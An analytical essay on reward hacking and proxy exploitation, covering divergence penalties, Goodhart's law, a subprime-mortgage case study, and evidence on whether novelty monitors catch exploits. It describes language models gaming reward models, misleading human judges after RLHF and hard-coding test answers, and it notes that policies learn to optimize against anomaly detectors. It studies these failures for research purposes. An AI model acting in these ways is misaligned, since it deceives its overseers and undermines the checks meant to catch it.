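A test on batches can detect an unusual mixture of records. Suppose rolled-over loans make up 1% of a branch's old records and 30% of its new ones. In a batch of 100 new records, the lender would expect about one rolled-over loan and find about 30. An alarm set to go off at five or more would do so in about 0.3% of ordinary batches and would almost never miss the change.

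The test must use the loans themselves, or features that separate the rolled-over loans from the others. If both groups have the same distribution of novelty scores, the average novelty score of a batch stays the same.

A batch test also reacts to real improvement, because it measures how far the optimizer has shifted the distribution, not whether the shift helped. Suppose the branch discovers that nurses, who make up 1% of its old borrowers, almost always repay, and raises their share to 30%. If the other borrowers stay in the same proportions to one another, the KL divergence is about 0.78 and the chi-squared divergence about 8.5, the same as for the rolled-over loans. The top 1% in the regressional example, whose average value rose by 1.88, have divergences of 4.6 and 99, the same as the outputs from the overvalued region.

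### What a correlated proxy guarantees

Developers nevertheless use these divergences as penalties. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes training a language model to maximize its reward minus a multiple of its KL divergence from a reference model. The penalty discourages the model from moving far enough from the reference model to exploit weaknesses in the reward model.

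Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) prove a guarantee for a penalty of this kind in *Correlated Proxies*. They study agents that take a series of actions. A policy π is the agent's rule for choosing actions, and its occupancy measure μ_π is the share of time the agent spends taking each action in each state, with later steps counting less. They compare an optimized policy with a base policy, such as typical human driving. A proxy is "r-correlated" if it has a correlation r > 0 with the true reward over the base policy's states and actions. They define reward hacking as optimizing a policy for such a proxy and getting less true reward than the base policy earns.

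Write Δ for the gain in average true reward over the base policy and Δ̃ for the gain in average proxy reward, each in units of that reward's SD under the base policy. The theorem states that

Δ ≥ (1/r) · [Δ̃ − √((1 − r²) · χ²(μ_π‖μ_base))]

The argument assumes that the optimized policy π never reaches a state-action pair with zero probability under the base policy. Measured in standard deviations, the proxy equals r times the true reward plus a leftover part that is uncorrelated with it. Moving from the base policy to π can change the average of this leftover by at most √(1 − r²) · √χ², so any larger gain in the proxy must come partly from the true reward.

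In the regressional example, where r is about 0.71, selecting the top quarter of cases raises the proxy by 1.27 SDs, with a chi-squared divergence of 3. The theorem guarantees a true gain of at least 0.07, and the actual gain is 0.90. Selecting the top 1% raises the proxy by 2.67 SDs, with a divergence of 99. The theorem then allows a loss of up to 6.2, although the actual gain is 1.88. Mild optimization of a decent proxy is therefore provably safe in this example, but the bound is too loose to be informative under strong optimization.

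To avoid reward hacking, Laidlaw and colleagues maximize the average proxy reward minus λ√χ², where λ is the proxy's SD multiplied by √(1 − r²). This penalty can work on familiar inputs. In the example where the proxy adds 10 points to 1% of cases, concentrating on those cases raises the average proxy score by 9.9 but incurs a penalty of 14.0, so staying with the original mixture is better. A per-input score may not flag any of the overrated cases. But a developer needs r to calculate the right λ, and estimating r requires true rewards for a sample of the base policy's behaviour.

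Laidlaw and colleagues tested the idea in five environments. In a traffic simulator, a few autonomous cars try to reduce everyone's commuting time, with average speed as the proxy. Without a penalty, the cars learned to block the on-ramps so that highway traffic could move freely. In three other simulators, a policy sets lockdown levels under a proxy that ignores their political downsides, gives insulin to diabetic patients under a proxy that emphasizes the cost of insulin, and controls a robot that waters tomatoes. The fifth task trains a language model against a small reward model, with a larger one as the true reward.

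The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, at the best penalty strength that the researchers tried. Higher is better.

| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | χ² penalty on actions | χ² penalty on states and actions | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.29 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
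| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −74.8 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.24 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

The second type of penalty takes into account the states that a policy reaches. This matters in the insulin results, where one policy gave slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step, but its patients ended up with glucose levels far outside the healthy range. Because its actions stayed close to the base policy's, an alarm for unusual actions would have missed the problem, which an alarm for unusual glucose levels could catch.

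Laidlaw and colleagues say that penalties on occupancy consistently did better than penalties on actions. This holds when the occupancy penalty covers states and actions together, but in the traffic simulator a chi-squared penalty on states alone did worse than the one on actions (−2.18 against −1.29).

The language model gives a single response, which makes the two types of penalty equivalent, so the researchers compared only chi-squared with KL. The chi-squared penalty grows much faster than the KL penalty for outputs that have become far more common. An output that is 10,000 times as common counts as 9.2 in the average that gives the KL divergence, but as 9,999 in the average that gives chi-squared. The median true reward was 16.94 with chi-squared and 16.81 with KL, a small difference given that the KL runs had a standard deviation of 0.27. Both were higher than the base policy's 16.37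 and the 9.16 reached by a model trained without a penalty.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, point out that choosing the penalty strength by the true reward, as Laidlaw and colleagues did, is impossible when nobody knows the true reward. Their own method trains a policy to do as well as possible under the worst reward function that has the assumed correlation with the proxy. This leads to a tighter bound:

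Δ ≥ rΔ̃ − √(1 − r²) · √(χ²(μ_π‖μ_base) − Δ̃²)

In the top-1% example, the largest possible loss falls from 6.2 to 4.9. But a little algebra shows that both bounds are above zero exactly when Δ̃² is greater than (1 − r²)χ², so the new bound rules out reward hacking for the same policies as the old one.

Nobody can calculate the occupancy divergence directly, so both methods train a classifier to distinguish the new policy's states and actions from the base policy's, and use its output to estimate the ratio between the two distributions. This is a learned test on the whole distribution. Liu, Sun and Zheng also found that the earlier method updated its classifier too few times at each step, so it underestimated the ratio and the policy still visited situations that the base policy rarely or never reached. Training the classifier more greatly reduced these visits.

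In the experiments, the new method had better worst-case returns than the old one, as expected, since it maximizes worst-case return. Its true rewards also remained competitive. On the language task, an ensemble of reward models improved only a little on the reference model's true reward.

### When optimization changes what the proxy means

So far, the optimizer has chosen different inputs while the relationship between an input and its true value has stayed the same. Optimization can also change that relationship. Goodhart originally made this point in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, where he wrote that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people try to use it for control.

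Economists at the Bank of England, including Goodhart, had estimated equations for how much money people in Britain wanted to hold. According to Hacche's *The demand for money in the United Kingdom*, one Bank paper had concluded that such equations explained the past accurately enough to be a useful guide for policy. But these equations describe how people behaved under earlier policies, and a new policy can give people reasons to behave differently. Economists call this objection the Lucas critique.

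A classifier creates similar incentives when people know how it works. Suppose 800 of 1,000 applicants have few store cards and a 5% risk of default, while the other 200 have many cards and a 20% risk. The 200 learn that the lender prefers people with few cards, and they all close most of their cards without changing how they spend. Now all 1,000 applicants have few cards, and 80 of them will default, so the risk for an applicant with few cards has risen from 5% to 8%.

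Each altered application looks like those of the lender's best customers. Applicants who game the model have reason to imitate people it already approves, so a novelty score may fall as the gaming spreads. A test on batches would detect that applicants with many cards had disappeared, but it would give the same result if closing the cards had made people safer borrowers.

Predictions can also change outcomes without anyone trying to game them, an effect that researchers call performative prediction. A lender might charge higher interest to borrowers whom it considers risky, and the higher payments might push some of them into default. Suppose a certain type of applicant would default 7% of the time at the normal interest rate, and each percentage point of predicted risk adds 0.3 points through higher interest. If the lender predicts a risk of p, the actual risk is then

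7% + 0.3p

A model that predicts a default rate of 7% causes a rate of 9.1%. Retraining on the new outcomes raises the prediction to 9.1%, which causes a default rate of about 9.7%. With repeated retraining, the prediction approaches 10%, where the predicted rate equals the rate it causes. The applications don't change at any stage, so this is pure concept shift, caused by the model, and a novelty score would not detect it.

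### Mortgages that looked the same on paper

Rajan, Seru and Vig (2009), in *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure*, found evidence of such a change in American subprime mortgages (loans to riskier borrowers). They studied about 2.9 million mortgages issued between 1997 and 2006 that lenders had securitized, or sold on to investors. Lenders securitized an average of about 35% of subprime loans in 1997–2000 and about 70% from 2001.

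A lender that keeps a loan has reason to interview the borrower and learn, say, whether the borrower's job is secure. Rajan and colleagues call such knowledge soft information, because an outsider can't verify it. Investors see only hard information, such as credit scores, so a lender that plans to sell the loan gains little from learning more. Rajan, Seru and Vig (2015), the published version of the study, adds that lenders had an incentive to make loans that rated well on the characteristics reported to investors, even when unreported characteristics pointed to a worse borrower. In the terms used here, the reported characteristics were a proxy for loan quality.

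Credit scores and loan-to-value ratios (the size of the loan relative to the value of the house) explained about 3% of the variation in interest rates in 1997 and about 50% in 2006. This is consistent with lenders relying less on soft information.

The researchers then fitted a logistic regression to loans from 1997–2000, using the borrower's credit score, loan-to-value ratio, interest rate, loan type and whether the borrower had documented income and assets. They kept this model fixed and used it to predict defaults within two years on later loans. The predicted rates below are the actual rates minus the average errors they report.

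| Year of loan | Predicted default rate | Actual default rate | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 12.0% | 16.0% | 4.0 |
| 2002 | 9.4% | 14.1% | 4.7 |
| 2003 | 6.9% | 11.9% | 5.0 |
| 2004 | 6.1% | 13.9% | 7.8 |
| 2005 | 6.4% | 21.1% | 14.7 |
| 2006 | 7.7% | 33.2% | 25.5 |

The gap was largest for borrowers with low credit scores and high loan-to-value ratios, for whom soft information should matter most. When the researchers refitted the model each year on all earlier loans, it underpredicted defaults on 2006 loans by 20.1 points for borrowers with little documentation and by 9.8 points for those with full documentation. As a control, they used models fitted to still earlier loans to predict defaults on poorly documented loans from 1999 and 2000, before heavy securitization. The errors were under one point and not statistically significant.

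Falling house prices explain part of the later failure. When the researchers gave the yearly refitted model the actual change in house prices over the two years after each loan, its average error fell from 8.3 to 4.9 points for 2005 loans and from 15.1 to 6.1 for 2006 loans. Falling prices can't explain the errors for 2001–2004 loans, because national prices did not fall in the two years after those loans.

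Rajan and colleagues also considered whether borrowers had temporarily inflated their credit scores. If so, the scores should have dropped soon after the loan, especially for low-scoring borrowers. But in a separate dataset, such drops were more common among high-scoring borrowers. Cheaper funding could also have led lenders to accept riskier borrowers. In that case, interest rates among people with the same credit score should have spread out, but they converged.

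The inputs changed too, so this was not a pure concept shift. Between 1997 and 2006, the average credit score rose from 611 to 636, the average loan-to-value ratio rose from 80.5% to 87.0%, and the share of loans with little documentation rose from 25% to 44%. A monitor that compared whole batches could have detected these changes. But the average credit score rose by only about a third of an SD and the average loan-to-value ratio by about two thirds, so a typical loan from 2006 would not have looked strange by itself. The higher credit scores also made the borrowers look safer.

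Kiefer and Mayock (2020), in *Why Do Models That Predict Failure Fail?*, doubt that securitization is the main explanation. Using mortgages of all kinds from 2004 to 2016, they fitted a separate model to each year's loans and tested it on the loans from every year. Both logistic regression and random forests, a more flexible method, could be very inaccurate for years other than the one they were fitted to. The errors continued after 2008, when private securitization of mortgages had almost disappeared. They attribute the errors to changes in the economy, which alter how the details recorded when a loan is made relate to the later events that trigger default.

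Their result shows that default models can fail without heavy securitization, but not that securitization was harmless in 2001–2004. The contrast between well and poorly documented loans still supports Rajan and colleagues' explanation, at least for subprime mortgages. Both studies describe models that went wrong because the meaning of the recorded details had changed. Kiefer and Mayock also trained models on loans from both good and bad economic times, which generally made the logistic regressions more stable but did little for the random forests.

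## How often exploitation lands on familiar inputs

A developer who relies on a novelty alarm to stop proxy exploitation needs to know what share of exploits look ordinary enough to pass it. Experiments on reward hacking usually report other results, such as whether a novelty penalty improves the true score, how well a detector separates bad policies from good ones, or how far the proxy and the true score diverge. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to measuring this share, because it labels individual hacked responses and sets an alarm threshold. But its main evidence is a series of plots in which the hacked responses lie far from ordinary ones, and these plots don't show how many hacked responses the threshold misses.

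### What a direct measurement would need

Write s for the novelty score of an output and t for the alarm threshold. The share is

share = P(s ≤ t | the output is an exploit)

To estimate how often exploitation occurs on familiar inputs, researchers need confirmed exploits, honest outputs for comparison, and a novelty threshold set in advance on the reference distribution.

A high-scoring wrong answer is an exploit only if optimizing for the proxy made the error more likely, since models also give wrong answers without any optimization. For a coding agent, a good candidate would be a patch that passes the tests the agent can see, fails hidden tests of the same behaviour, and contains hard-coded answers to the visible tests. For a chatbot, it could be a response that the reward model prefers to the unoptimized model's response, but that a careful judge independent of the reward model considers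 worse.

The honest outputs should answer the same prompts as the exploits, come from the same stage of training and have similar proxy scores, because optimization tends to make good outputs a little unusual too. Suppose researchers confirm 200 exploits and set the alarm to flag 5% of reference outputs. If it flags 80 of the exploits, 60% pass, with a 95% confidence interval of about 53% to 67%. If the alarm also flags 30% of the matched honest outputs, it is mostly reacting to optimization in general, even though it flags exploits eight times as often as reference outputs.

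The measured share of familiar-looking exploits also depends on how researchers search for them. Suppose half of 100 exploits look familiar. If researchers check 90% of the outputs that set off the alarm but only 10% of the others, they will find about 45 novel exploits and 5 familiar ones, so the familiar share will appear to be 10% instead of 50%. Checking outputs at random avoids this bias, as does weighting each discovery by the inverse of its chance of being checked (45/0.9 = 50 and 5/0.1 = 50). Some version of this bias probably affects most known examples of reward hacking, since people notice strange behaviour first.

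### Exploits that look atypical

The clearest support for novelty penalties comes from Yu and colleagues, who penalize each answer by a predictor's error in reproducing a reward model's features. They had a small language model (Llama 3.2, three billion parameters) answer each problem up to 512 times and kept the answer with the best score. The true reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. They trained the predictor only on the language model's answers to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but also tested it on MATH-500, which contains harder mathematics, and BigBench-Hard, which tests other kinds of reasoning.

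Each cell below gives the best accuracy at any number of draws, followed by the accuracy at 512 draws.

| How the answer is chosen | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest reward | 79.3%, 71.5% | 11.5%, 8.5% | 17.3%, 1.7% |
| Highest reward after the penalty | 82.6%, 81.1% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |
| Most typical, ignoring the reward | 81.3%, 80.3% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

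On GSM8K, accuracy fell by nearly eight points when the reward model chose from too many answers. With 512 answers to choose from, the penalty raised accuracy by 9.6 points, more than that loss. This suggests that many of the exploits were atypical, at least in the reward model's features.

The rule in the last row ignores the reward model and so can't exploit it. Anything it gains over a random draw must come from typical answers being right more often. It did better than the combined rule on both harder sets and nearly as well on GSM8K, so some of the penalty's benefit probably doesn't come from preventing exploitation.

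Formatting explains part of it. The prompt asked the model to put its final number after a special marker. Yu and colleagues note that most answers to easy problems contain the right number but some don't follow the format, and the penalty filters those out. In one example, a problem about three people's laundry, the response with the highest reward out of 1,000 took half of the wrong person's amount, reached a wrong answer and left out the marker. The penalty moved it to 996th place, which the researchers attribute mainly to the missing format. The same mistake might have looked typical if the response had included the marker.

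Yu and colleagues also prove that their penalty beats plain best-of-n in a simplified model, but the proof assumes that the reward model errs only in atypical directions. Each response is a vector y, its true reward is θ*·y and its learned reward is θ̂·y. The two rewards agree on a subspace V, which stands for everything the reward model has learned correctly. Writing ⊥ for the part of a vector outside V, the overestimate is

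θ̂·y − θ*·y = θ̂⊥·y⊥ ≤ ‖θ̂⊥‖ · ‖y⊥‖

The predictor learns the features on V, so its error grows roughly in proportion to ‖y⊥‖, and a large enough λ cancels any overestimate. If the reward model also has a wrong weight inside V, such as too much credit for agreeing with the user, that weight raises the scores of responses with no component outside V, for which the penalty is zero.

Miao and colleagues looked at individual responses after reinforcement learning. Their reward model compresses each response X into a list of numbers S, and its training tries to keep only the information that helps to predict the human preference Y. The goal is to maximize

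I(S; Y) − β · I(X; S | Y)

where I is the information that one quantity carries about another and β sets how strongly to compress. They then measure how far each response lies from those the language model wrote before reinforcement learning, using the Mahalanobis distance between the compressed versions. If the earlier responses follow a Gaussian distribution, the squared distance has a known distribution and can be converted into a p-value. The alarm flags any response with a p-value below 0.01. With two numbers per response, that would mean a distance above about 3.

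Across 15 datasets and four language models with seven or eight billion parameters, the responses that GPT-4 judged to be hacked consistently lay far from the earlier responses, while the others stayed close to them. The proportion of flagged responses was low early in training and then rose sharply. Using the distance as a penalty in training also helped. On prompts that test harmlessness, GPT-4 preferred the responses of a Llama 2 model trained with the penalty in 39.2% of comparisons, preferred those of the same model trained without it in 16.3%, and called the rest ties.

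These results probably overstate how much a novelty alarm would catch. GPT-4 used a list of known problems: excessive caution, answers that miss the question, and wordy or repetitive text. A fluent answer that confirms the user's mistake fits none of these descriptions, so GPT-4 would probably have counted it as normal. The researchers also discarded the most extreme earlier responses before estimating the ordinary distribution. This narrows the distribution, so the alarm should flag more than 1% of ordinary responses.

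The effect also depended on the features and the distance measure. In the features of a standard reward model, outliers did not reliably correspond to hacked responses. Even in the compressed features, hacked and normal responses overlapped heavily under plain Euclidean distance. A developer with a standard reward model therefore can't assume that hacked responses will appear as outliers.

A deliberate search can find much stranger text. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025), Bukharin and colleagues trained a language model to produce low-quality, out-of-distribution responses that large reward models scored highly. Some of these responses were close to nonsense.

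### Exploits that ensembles and people accept

An exploit can be far from the training data and still look familiar to an ensemble. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, trained five language models from scratch with different random seeds and turned each into a reward model. The ensemble did better than its members. In one best-of-n test, the summaries it chose beat the unoptimized model's in 90% of comparisons, against 85.3% for the average single model. The members' scores often differed, and averaging them removed some individual errors.

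Averaging the ensemble's five members did not remove errors that all five shared. When the researchers trained an assistant against the ensemble, about half of its answers were lists, compared with about 8% in the human preference data. Summaries from a model trained for quality doubled in length, while those from a model trained for factual accuracy became shorter and lost many of their numbers. All five members gave these changes higher scores.

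This result is not evidence of exploitation on familiar inputs, though it can be mistaken for it. Eisenstein and colleagues describe the outputs as dramatically different from the preference data and suggest that all the reward models extrapolated in the same wrong direction. A distance-based score might have flagged summaries of twice the usual length, even though the ensemble's members agreed about them.

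The lists are a less clear case. About one answer in twelve was already a list, so a single list would not look strange. But 50 lists in a batch of 100 answers, instead of the usual 8, would be obvious.

The study also shows why confirming an exploit requires an independent judge, since a judge that shares the proxy's errors will miss the exploits that depend on them. Eisenstein and colleagues checked the optimized models with a larger reward model trained on the same preference data, and again with a language model that had not seen those data. The language model found more reward hacking.

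Human judges can miss exploits too. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues (2024) gave people a few minutes to assess answers from language models before and after RLHF. After RLHF, people accepted wrong answers more often, by 24.1 percentage points on reading-comprehension questions and 18.3 points on programming problems. The wrong answers had become more convincing, so presumably they were not conspicuously odd. But people were judging whether an answer seemed right, not how far it was from earlier answers, so a novelty score might have flagged some of the answers they accepted.

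### Policies that act like a trusted one

An alarm can also compare what a policy does with what a trusted policy would do. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, built an early benchmark for this from simulators of road traffic and a pandemic. For each of five tasks, the detector gets one policy with acceptable results and must decide which of the other policies are problematic. At regular steps, it compares the probabilities that the trusted and unknown policies give each action in the situation the unknown policy has reached. The researchers tested three detectors. One averages the Jensen–Shannon divergence over the whole run, another averages the Hellinger distance, and the third takes the range of the Hellinger distance.

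Each detector had an AUROC below 0.6 on at least one task. The best detector for each task scored between 0.71 and 0.89, but no detector was best on every task. On the pandemic task, where the proxy ignored the political cost of restrictions, the average Jensen–Shannon divergence scored 0.45 and the range of the Hellinger distance scored 0.88.

One possible reason is that a policy can do harm through a few unusual decisions. Suppose a problematic policy differs from the trusted one by 0.01 on 195 days and by 0.9 on the other five, an average difference of about 0.03. A harmless policy that differs by 0.05 every day has a higher average, so a detector based on averages ranks the harmless policy as more suspicious. A detector based on the range ranks them correctly, because the range is 0.89 for the problematic policy and zero for the harmless one.

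The benchmark is too small to show that such detectors are generally poor. The tasks have only 10 to 23 policies each. On the pandemic task, six were problematic and seven acceptable, so the AUROC is computed from 42 pairs. Random guessing would give scores with an SD of about 0.17, so a result of 0.45 or 0.6 is indistinguishable from guessing. The 0.88 is more than two SDs above chance, though it is the best of three attempts.

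The benchmark compares actions, so it also doesn't measure how novel the inputs are. Ordinary-looking actions can still lead to unusual situations, as slightly smaller insulin doses did in Laidlaw and colleagues' simulator.

### Rubrics that reward a template

More recent work has found a similar split between proxy and true quality when the proxy is a rubric. A rubric is a list of criteria for a good answer, and an AI judge decides which ones a response meets. If criterion k has weight w_k, and s_k is 1 when the judge considers it met and 0 otherwise, the reward is

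reward = Σ w_k s_k / Σ w_k

Suppose a medical rubric gives 5 points for naming a dangerous drug interaction and 1 point each for clear language, good organization and a kind tone. An answer that earns the three style points but misses the interaction should get 3/8. If the judge accepts a vague warning about "other medicines" as naming the interaction, the answer gets 8/8, and training will encourage more answers like it.

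Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, trained language models against such rubrics and had two judges grade the responses every 20 steps. One was GPT-4o mini, which was also the training judge, and the other was Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model from a different company. On hard medical questions, both judges' scores for an eight-billion-parameter model rose at first. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell by about 22 points from its peak.

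The stronger judge can also be wrong, but a constant bias in either judge can't make one score fall while the other rises. Late in training on the medical rubrics, the training judge accepted about 40% of all criteria when the stronger judge rejected them.

Yang and colleagues attribute the exploitation to shortcuts that work for many prompts. For example, opening every answer with a bulleted summary can satisfy a "well-organized" criterion whatever the summary contains. Late in training, the model's responses were less varied and more like templates. Any one of them might be scored as a good ordinary answer, especially if the score depends mainly on style, but a test on a batch could detect their similarity. The study compares judges and does not compute a novelty score for each response, so it can't show how many exploits a novelty detector would have missed.

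The study's remedy works without detecting novelty. It removes a random subset of the criteria from the reward at each training step, so a shortcut that exploits one criterion isn't rewarded every time. With about half of the criteria removed, the stronger judge's average score late in training was 57.4% on the science questions, compared with 50.4% for the original method, and 30.1% on the medical ones, compared with 28.2%. The science score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points for the original method.

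### When distance and disagreement point in opposite directions

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimism's Paradox*, report that responses moved closer to the reward models' training data while the reward models' scores differed more from one another, the reverse of the ensemble result from 2023. They trained three versions of a 14-billion-parameter model on human preferences, each with a different value of β, a setting that keeps the model close to its starting point. They then optimized each version against an ensemble of three small reward models and checked its answers on GSM8K.

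| β | Distance from the reward models' training data | Ensemble disagreement | Reported hacking damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.31 | About 0.175 | 1.80 | 31.1 |
| 1.00 | In between | 2.03 | 43.0 |
| 2.38 | About 0.163 | 2.09 | 145.8 |

If the results are taken at face value, the most cautious version hacked the most, and it did so on responses that a distance-based score would rate as the most familiar. Ensemble disagreement would have given some warning, but it rose by only 16% while the reported damage more than quadrupled.

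Three problems make these results less reliable. The study measured distance before optimizing the models against the ensemble, so the low distances do not describe the exploits. The measurements also contradict the claim in the introduction and conclusion that the cautious version's responses moved away from the training data. With only three settings, a perfect ranking in the predicted direction would occur by chance one time in six, yet the paper reports it as statistically significant.

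The measure of damage is also hard to trust. It divides the proxy and true scores by their starting values, subtracts the true result from the proxy result, and adds up the positive differences over time. But the difference was mostly negative, and in one run it reached about −3 million, presumably because a starting value was close to zero. By the paper's definition, a negative difference means the proxy improved less than the true score, which is the opposite of reward hacking, but Sahoo and colleagues interpret it as the proxy overestimating true performance.

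The study shows that distance and ensemble disagreement do not always rise and fall together. Its evidence is too weak to show that exploitation happened on familiar inputs, or that disagreement would reliably detect it on those inputs.

### Why the results differ

| Study | Optimizer | Proxy | Novelty measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | Best-of-512 | Reward model | Prediction error on the reward model's features | On GSM8K, the penalty raised accuracy at 512 draws from 71.5% to 81.1% |
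| Miao and colleagues | Reinforcement learning | Reward model | Mahalanobis distance in compressed features | Responses that GPT-4 labelled as hacked were outliers |
| Eisenstein and colleagues | Best-of-n and reinforcement learning | Ensemble of five reward models | Agreement within the ensemble, and changes in length and format | Outputs moved far from the preference data, but all members approved |
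| Pan and colleagues | Reinforcement learning | Hand-written rewards in simulators | Distance from a trusted policy's actions | Each detector had an AUROC below 0.6 on at least one of five tasks |
| Yang and colleagues | Reinforcement learning | AI judge with a rubric | None; compared two judges | The training judge's score rose while the stronger judge's fell |
| Sahoo and colleagues | Reinforcement learning | Ensemble of three reward models | Distance from training data, and ensemble disagreement | Distance fell and disagreement rose, in three settings only |

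The share of exploitation that lands on familiar inputs may depend on the optimizer, the length of training and the size of the model. Eisenstein and colleagues found that reinforcement learning moved their models much further from the starting point than best-of-n did. Within a single run, Miao and colleagues saw few outliers early on and many later. In the traffic simulator, Pan and colleagues found that small policies let cars merge onto the highway, while larger ones learned to block the on-ramp. None of the language models in these experiments has more than 14 billion parameters, so the results are a poor guide to what the strongest current models would find.

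The features that the score uses can matter as much as the exploits. Yu and colleagues repeated their GSM8K experiment with a predictor that learned to reproduce a random network's features instead of the reward model's. They kept the language model, reward model and problems the same. Without a penalty, accuracy at 512 draws was 71.2%. The best setting with the reward model's features raised it to 81.0%, but the best setting with random features reached only 74.9%. Many answers that looked atypical in the reward model's features must have looked ordinary in the random ones.

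Making the predictor more accurate did not help either. The versions that best reproduced the reward model's features gave accuracies of 78.4% to 80.2% at 512 draws, while simpler versions with about twice the error gave 81.3% to 82.2%. Yu and colleagues explain that a very accurate predictor also succeeds on atypical answers, so its error no longer distinguishes them. Two developers could therefore measure different shares for the same set of exploits because they built their predictors differently.

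Whether exploits look novel or familiar also depends on the cause of the proxy's error. Raters in the summarization data slightly preferred longer summaries, and optimization amplified this preference until the summaries were twice as long. This kind of error grows as the optimizer moves away from the data, so the worst exploits tend to be novel. Giving too much credit for agreement, or for looking "well-organized", already distorts the scores of ordinary responses, so exploits of these errors can look familiar.

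Penalizing novelty can also raise the share of exploits that look familiar. Suppose 1% of a model's outputs are strange exploits with a proxy score of 10, another 1% are familiar-looking exploits with a score of 8, and the best honest output in any set of 100 scores 6. Best-of-100 then selects a strange exploit about 63% of the time and a familiar-looking one about 23% of the time, so about 27% of the selected exploits look familiar. If a novelty penalty subtracts 5 from the score of every strange output, the strange exploits drop to 5 and are never selected. A familiar-looking exploit is now selected whenever the set contains one, which is about 63% of the time. Exploitation falls from 87% of selections to 63%, but every remaining exploit looks familiar.

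Reinforcement learning should produce the same effect, since a policy that gains nothing from strange exploits still gains from familiar ones. Pan and colleagues warn that a policy trained against an anomaly detector will also optimize against the detector. Researchers would have to measure the share again on new exploits, after training with the penalty, to learn how well an alarm works in practice. In the GSM8K experiment, accuracy with the penalty still fell by 1.5 points between its peak and 512 draws. Familiar-looking exploits could explain that drop, but so could atypical ones whose rewards were high enough to outweigh the penalty.

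## Detecting the errors with fresh labels

An audit label is a judgment of the true answer or value for a chosen case, obtained after deployment. Audit labels provide information about how inputs relate to correct answers now, which novelty scores don't. If a lender's model predicts that 10 of 100 salaried borrowers will default and 30 do, the lender can see that something is wrong even though every application looked ordinary. Labels take time and money to collect, so an auditor has to decide how many to get and for which cases.

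### How many labels an audit needs

Suppose a system fails on a share p of its cases and an auditor labels n cases at random. The chance that none of them is a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To catch at least one failure with 95% probability, the auditor must bring that chance down to 5%, which requires

n ≥ log(0.05) / log(1 − p)

For a 1% failure rate the right-hand side is 298.07, so the auditor needs 299 labels. A 5% rate takes 59 labels and a 0.1% rate takes 2,995. When p is small, log(1 − p) is close to −p, and log(0.05) is close to −3, so n is roughly 3/p. If each label takes a loan officer half an hour, the 1% rate requires about 150 hours of work and the 0.1% rate about 1,500.

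The number of labels needed does not depend on how familiar the failures look. By the same rule, an auditor who labels 300 random examples and finds no failures can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%.

Detecting a change in the error rate takes more labels than finding a first failure. If a model has always been wrong on 10% of cases and the rate rises to 12%, a test with a 5% chance of a false alarm needs about 1,470 labels to detect the rise four times out of five.

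### Which cases to label

Suppose a chatbot trained against a reward model has given 10,000 answers, and 100 of them are bad. None of the bad answers is among the 500 most novel, but training has pushed 60 of them into the 500 with the highest rewards. The table treats each draw as independent.

| Where the auditor looks | Share of bad answers there | Labels for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|
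| The 500 most novel answers | 0% | No number is enough |
| All answers, at random | 1% | 299 |
| The 500 answers with the highest rewards | 12% | 24 |

Here the auditor could label all 500 of the strangest outputs and find no errors. It is better to label outputs with high rewards, because the optimizer has been searching for those, but this only works if the proxy's errors are among them. For example, if the lender's model wrongly rates people with many store cards as average borrowers, few of them will be among its top scorers.

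A sample of top-scoring answers also exaggerates the overall failure rate, in this example by a factor of 12. One compromise is to split 300 labels evenly between random answers and top-scoring ones. The random half gives an unbiased estimate of the overall rate and by itself has a 78% chance of catching at least one failure.

The labeled sample has to come from the optimized system's own outputs. In an earlier example, 1% of a model's ordinary outputs fell in a region that the proxy overvalued, and best-of-100 picked one of them 63% of the time. To be 95% sure of finding at least one, an auditor needs to label 299 ordinary outputs but only 3 selected ones. Even if 300 labeled ordinary outputs contain no failures, the failure rate could still be nearly 1%, which best-of-100 could raise to about 63%. Reinforcement learning can amplify much rarer outputs, so the auditor has to take a new sample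 after each round of training.

### Watching the error rate

When labels arrive steadily, a program can track the model's error rate and raise an alarm when it climbs. The Drift Detection Method (DDM), from 2004, is one of the simplest. After i labelled cases, it computes the error rate so far, pᵢ, and its standard deviation:

sᵢ = √(pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/i)

When pᵢ + sᵢ reaches a new low, DDM stores the two values as p_min and s_min. It gives a warning when pᵢ + sᵢ reaches p_min + 2s_min and an alarm when it reaches p_min + 3s_min. The developer then retrains the model on recent cases, and the count starts again.

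Suppose the lowest point comes after 1,000 labels, with an error rate of 10%. Then s_min is about 0.0095 and the alarm threshold is about 12.8%. If the model now starts to fail on 30% of cases, the detector needs about 100 more labels to raise the alarm. If the change comes after 10,000 labels, it needs about 300, because the new errors are averaged with a longer record of good results. Another detector, ADWIN (adaptive windowing), avoids this extra delay by keeping only a window of recent results. It repeatedly splits the window into an older and a newer part, and drops the older part when their averages differ by more than chance would explain.

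These detectors ignore what the inputs look like, so a familiar-looking error counts as much as any other. But they respond only to a rise in the error rate. If a model has been wrong about store-card users since its first day, its error rate is steady, and people can find the problem only by examining the cases themselves.

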